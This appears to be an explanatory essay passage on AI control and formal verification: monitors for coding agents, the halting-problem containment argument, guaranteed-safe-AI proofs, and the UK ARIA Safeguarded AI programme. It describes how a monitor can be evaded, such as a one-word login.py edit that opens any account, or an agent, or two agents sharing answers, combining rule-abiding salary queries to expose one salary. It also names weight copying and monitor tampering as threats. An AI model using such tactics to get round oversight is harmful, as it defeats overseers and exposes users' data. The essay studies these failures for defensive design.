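A programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a website's login page, and the rule set lets the agent edit login.py. One line in that file turns a visitor away if the password is wrong or the account is locked. The agent changes "or" to "and". The site now turns away only visitors with both a wrong password and a locked account, so any password opens any unlocked account. The monitor receives the same action, a write to login.py, whether the edit speeds up the page or opens the accounts.

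Labels don't reveal the problem, because no secret has moved. More than a fifth of the replayable runs outside Tether's main test needed a judgement about content. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted language model that classifies the content and reports the result to the monitor as an abstract action. The guarantee would then hold only if the model classified the content correctly.

The company could instead write a specification for the login page, such as "nobody enters an account without its password", and require a proof that each edit satisfies it. A proof checker would reject the bad edit. This turns a question about meaning into a rule a monitor can enforce, but someone has to write a specification for every part of the program whose failure would matter.

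Advice is harder to control. Suppose an agent can only answer an accountant's questions. The accountant asks whether an invoice is genuine, the agent wrongly answers that it is, and the accountant pays a fraudster. The payment went through even though the monitor controlled everything the agent did, because the accountant made it. A proof checker can't determine whether the invoice is genuine, because that depends on facts outside the computer. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee.

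They also argue that the most serious failures of agents have to cross a boundary that a monitor can guard. Their examples include copying a model's weights to another computer, making irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems. This is a good argument about the agent's own actions. But an agent can also cause serious harm through the people and programs that act on its output, as when the edited login page lets someone else empty the accounts later.

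### Harm that builds up over many actions

Another company lets an agent ask for the average salary of any group of at least five employees. The rule is meant to keep each person's salary private. The agent asks about a team of ten and gets 52,000 euros, then asks about the same team without Ana and gets 50,000. Both questions obey the rule, but the ten people earn 520,000 euros in total and the nine earn 450,000, so the agent can work out that Ana earns 70,000.

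A monitor with a memory could refuse any question about a group that differs from an earlier group by fewer than five people. The agent can get around this too. Let P and Q be two separate groups of five employees, neither of which includes Ana. The agent asks for the average salary of Ana and P together, then of P and Q together, then of Q alone. It multiplies each average by the size of its group to get a total, and calculates

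Ana's salary = total(Ana and P) − total(P and Q) + total(Q).

Any two of these groups differ by at least five people, so the stricter rule allows all three questions. A monitor could store every answered question and check whether any combination reveals a single salary. This would protect Ana from one agent, but two agents with separate monitors could each ask some of the questions and then share the answers. The monitors would need a shared record, and even that would not include what the agents had learned elsewhere.

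Anjana Rajan, who runs the software company Atalanta, made this point more generally in a keynote at the 2026 seL4 summit. According to the seL4 Foundation's abstract, each component of a system may behave exactly as proved while the whole remains unpredictable. The abstract gives no data, but the salary example shows one way this can happen. Each monitor's proof covers the questions that monitor receives, so it can't guarantee Ana's privacy, which depends on all the answers together.

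### Can a program decide whether another program is harmful?

A monitor would not need such rules if it could determine directly whether a program will harm anyone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no program can do this in general. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise.

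Their proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops when it runs on I. Now suppose that a program called Harm could always determine whether a given program will harm people. Someone could then write another program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

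Step 1 cannot hurt anyone, and HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T stops. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I. By applying Harm to HaltHarm, a programmer could solve the halting problem for any T and I. Turing proved this impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking all harmful programs and no harmless ones, where each program is considered together with its input. Their proof that no checker can do this is sound. But preventing harm requires only that a checker block all harmful programs, even if it also blocks harmless ones. A checker that blocks everything meets this weaker requirement.

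A monitor can also prevent the harm without predicting whether T will stop. It can let HaltHarm start, let T run for any length of time, and refuse step 2 if the program reaches it. If T runs forever, the monitor interferes with nothing. This works because the harm is a single recognisable action that has to pass through the monitor. The theorem matters more when someone must approve a program that will later run where no monitor can intervene, such as a script for a customer's computer.

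The theorem implies that a checker that never approves a harmful program must block infinitely many harmless ones. If it blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions, and the checker with this list would correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, which the theorem rules out. A better checker can still approve more of the harmless programs.

How much the checker limits people in practice depends on whether they need the programs it blocks. Linux already rejects any small program that ContractWarden would run inside the kernel if it cannot show that the program will finish, and this excludes some programs that would have finished. Programmers can usually rewrite a short program to pass the check, but rewriting a large one would be much harder.

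Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five working states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq, even though no general method exists.

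Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it can help contain a superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs the state of the world as its input. In a containment design, only the monitor and its interface have to be restricted in this way, and the model can be as complex as its developers like. But the doubt also applies to the model's output. A plan for stopping an epidemic is valuable because of its consequences, which a monitor that only checks typed actions cannot judge. If the monitor refused every plan it could not judge, people would lose the help they wanted.

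### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the checker a mathematical model of those consequences. In this design, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

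*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives an example of such a specification. It limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what that probability would be if the system did nothing. A simpler version with a fixed limit shows how such a proof can work.

Suppose an AI system assigns staff in a hospital pharmacy where two orders are waiting. In the world model, the backlog grows by one order each hour with probability 1/3 and shrinks by one with probability 2/3, until it reaches zero. Patients start to miss doses if the backlog reaches ten orders. The specification requires the probability of reaching ten to be below 1%.

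The proof uses a function of the number of waiting orders, x:

V(x) = 2^(x − 10).

V is never negative, and it equals 1 when x is 10. An hour later, x is either one higher, which doubles V, or one lower, which halves it. The average value of V after an hour is therefore

(1/3) × 2V(x) + (2/3) × V(x)/2 = V(x).

So V stays the same on average while the process runs. Let p be the probability that the backlog reaches ten. Those cases contribute p × 1 to the final average, and the others contribute at least zero. The final average equals the starting value, V(2) = 2⁻⁸, so p is at most 2⁻⁸, or about 0.39%, and the plan meets the specification.

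Finding a suitable V can take a lot of searching, but checking this one takes a line of arithmetic, so an untrusted AI system can do the searching. Ammann expects trained neural networks to supply such functions for systems where nobody could write one by hand, and a small trusted program to check them.

A monitor could also use V to accept only staffing decisions that do not raise V's average value. The limit of 0.39% would then hold for the whole sequence of decisions, however the learned policy chose them. This addresses harm that builds up over many actions, provided the world model is accurate.

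*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, on hardware that also provably enforces its rules. AI tools would write the proofs and turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that other tools can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a very capable adversary cannot do what a valid proof shows to be impossible. The argument holds only for what the proof covers, so its strength depends on the world model and the specification.

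### Can the world model be good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as those symbols match the world. He adds that many of the harms people fear most, such as an engineered disease, involve processes too complex to model accurately.

If the pharmacy's staff are ill and the backlog is as likely to grow as to shrink, the average of x/10 stays constant, where x is the number of orders waiting, and x/10 gives the exact risk that the backlog reaches ten. Starting from two orders, that risk is 20%, about 50 times the proved limit, even though every step of the proof is still valid. Similarly, a valid proof about a car's brakes may not hold on a wet road.

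One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. The theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* aim for models that over-approximate, meaning they allow for everything that could happen, and more. If the probability of growth could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2, the verifier has to assume 1/2 and reject the plan until the pharmacy adds staff. The guarantee still holds, but the pharmacy pays for staff it often won't need.

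Ammann also proposes comparing observations with the world model while the system runs. Suppose the backlog grows in 12 of the first 20 hours and shrinks in the other eight. Under the original model, the probability of 12 or more increases in 20 hours is only about 1.3%, so an alarm would be reasonable. But the backlog is now six, and if the true probability of growth is 1/2, the risk of reaching ten is already 60%. The comparison helps only if the pharmacy can still call in extra staff, its equivalent of a Simplex fallback.

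These replies are convincing for a pharmacy or an electricity grid, where people have records of what usually happens and can measure the result. They are much weaker for advice or new biological designs. A model cautious enough to allow for every way a reader might respond to a text would rule out almost any text. So the critics are largely right about open-ended outputs, but their argument does not rule out useful guarantees for narrow tasks.

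The specification can be wrong even if the world model is right. The limit of ten orders stands in for the real concern, that patients might miss doses. One late order for an urgent drug could do more harm than nine for skin cream.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a world model and a specification.

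The programme first funded both theory and applications. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, tasked with defining common languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees. In another project, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

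In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that new models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although existing projects continued. According to the programme's home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this assumption turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper around one copy of a model does little good if anyone can use a similar model without a gatekeeper. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement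 on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on using AI to prove that software and hardware are secure. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In a further round, teams can apply by 31 October 2026 for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a separate team will attack the resulting products with AI tools. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and similar networks as the first demonstration.

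So far the programme has produced theory, models of particular industries and tools still in development. It has not shown that a gatekeeper can keep an advanced model safe in the physical world, and ARIA has dropped the phase that would have tested this most directly, citing the speed of AI progress. ARIA does not report that the mathematics failed. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems as the tools improve.

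### Who writes the rules, and who checks them?

Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Rule sets are hard to examine because they are long and full of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues note that practical rules for SELinux, a part of Linux that enforces written access rules, took about five years to develop.

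A reviewer can check a long rule set by asking a short question about it. In Tether, the reviewer describes a starting condition and a bad state. A language model then searches for either a proof that no permitted sequence of actions leads to the bad state or a sequence that does, and Lean checks the result.

This method would have exposed the mistake in the backup rule without requiring the author to imagine a broken backup program. The author could have defined the bad state as having fewer than three backups, and the starting condition as having at least three. The search would soon have found an example in which all three backups are more than 30 days old and the agent deletes one.

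Such questions cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought to state. They also depend on correct labels. If someone marks the salary file as Public, it can leave the machine without violating the theorem that Secret data never does.

Language models can draft rules and questions, but they can leave out the rule that matters, as one did for PocketFlow. That case and the bugs in verified distributed systems suggest that reviewers should spend their time on the specification.

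Having two models separately draft rules from the same description may help. Progent already uses a solver to compare an old rule set with a new one, and a similar tool could find an action that one draft permits and the other forbids. A person would then decide which draft is right. The comparison would not find mistakes that appear in both drafts, and such mistakes are likely if the description is incomplete.

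People are poor at approving long series of requests, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. They may do better with a few concrete cases. It is much easier to decide whether an agent may delete the last three backups than whether 24 rules are correct. Ammann's plan includes tools that would show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but it presents the tools as goals and gives no evidence yet that they improve people's decisions.

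Some choices in a specification are about whose interests to put first, which is not a technical question. In the pharmacy, a limit of 0.1% protects patients better than a limit of 1%, but it could require more staff, at the hospital's expense. According to Ammann, how affected people should take part in such choices is an open research problem. She also raises a problem for anyone who receives a proof from someone else, such as a regulator. The regulator can rerun the proof checker, but also needs evidence that the proof is about the system the hospital actually uses.
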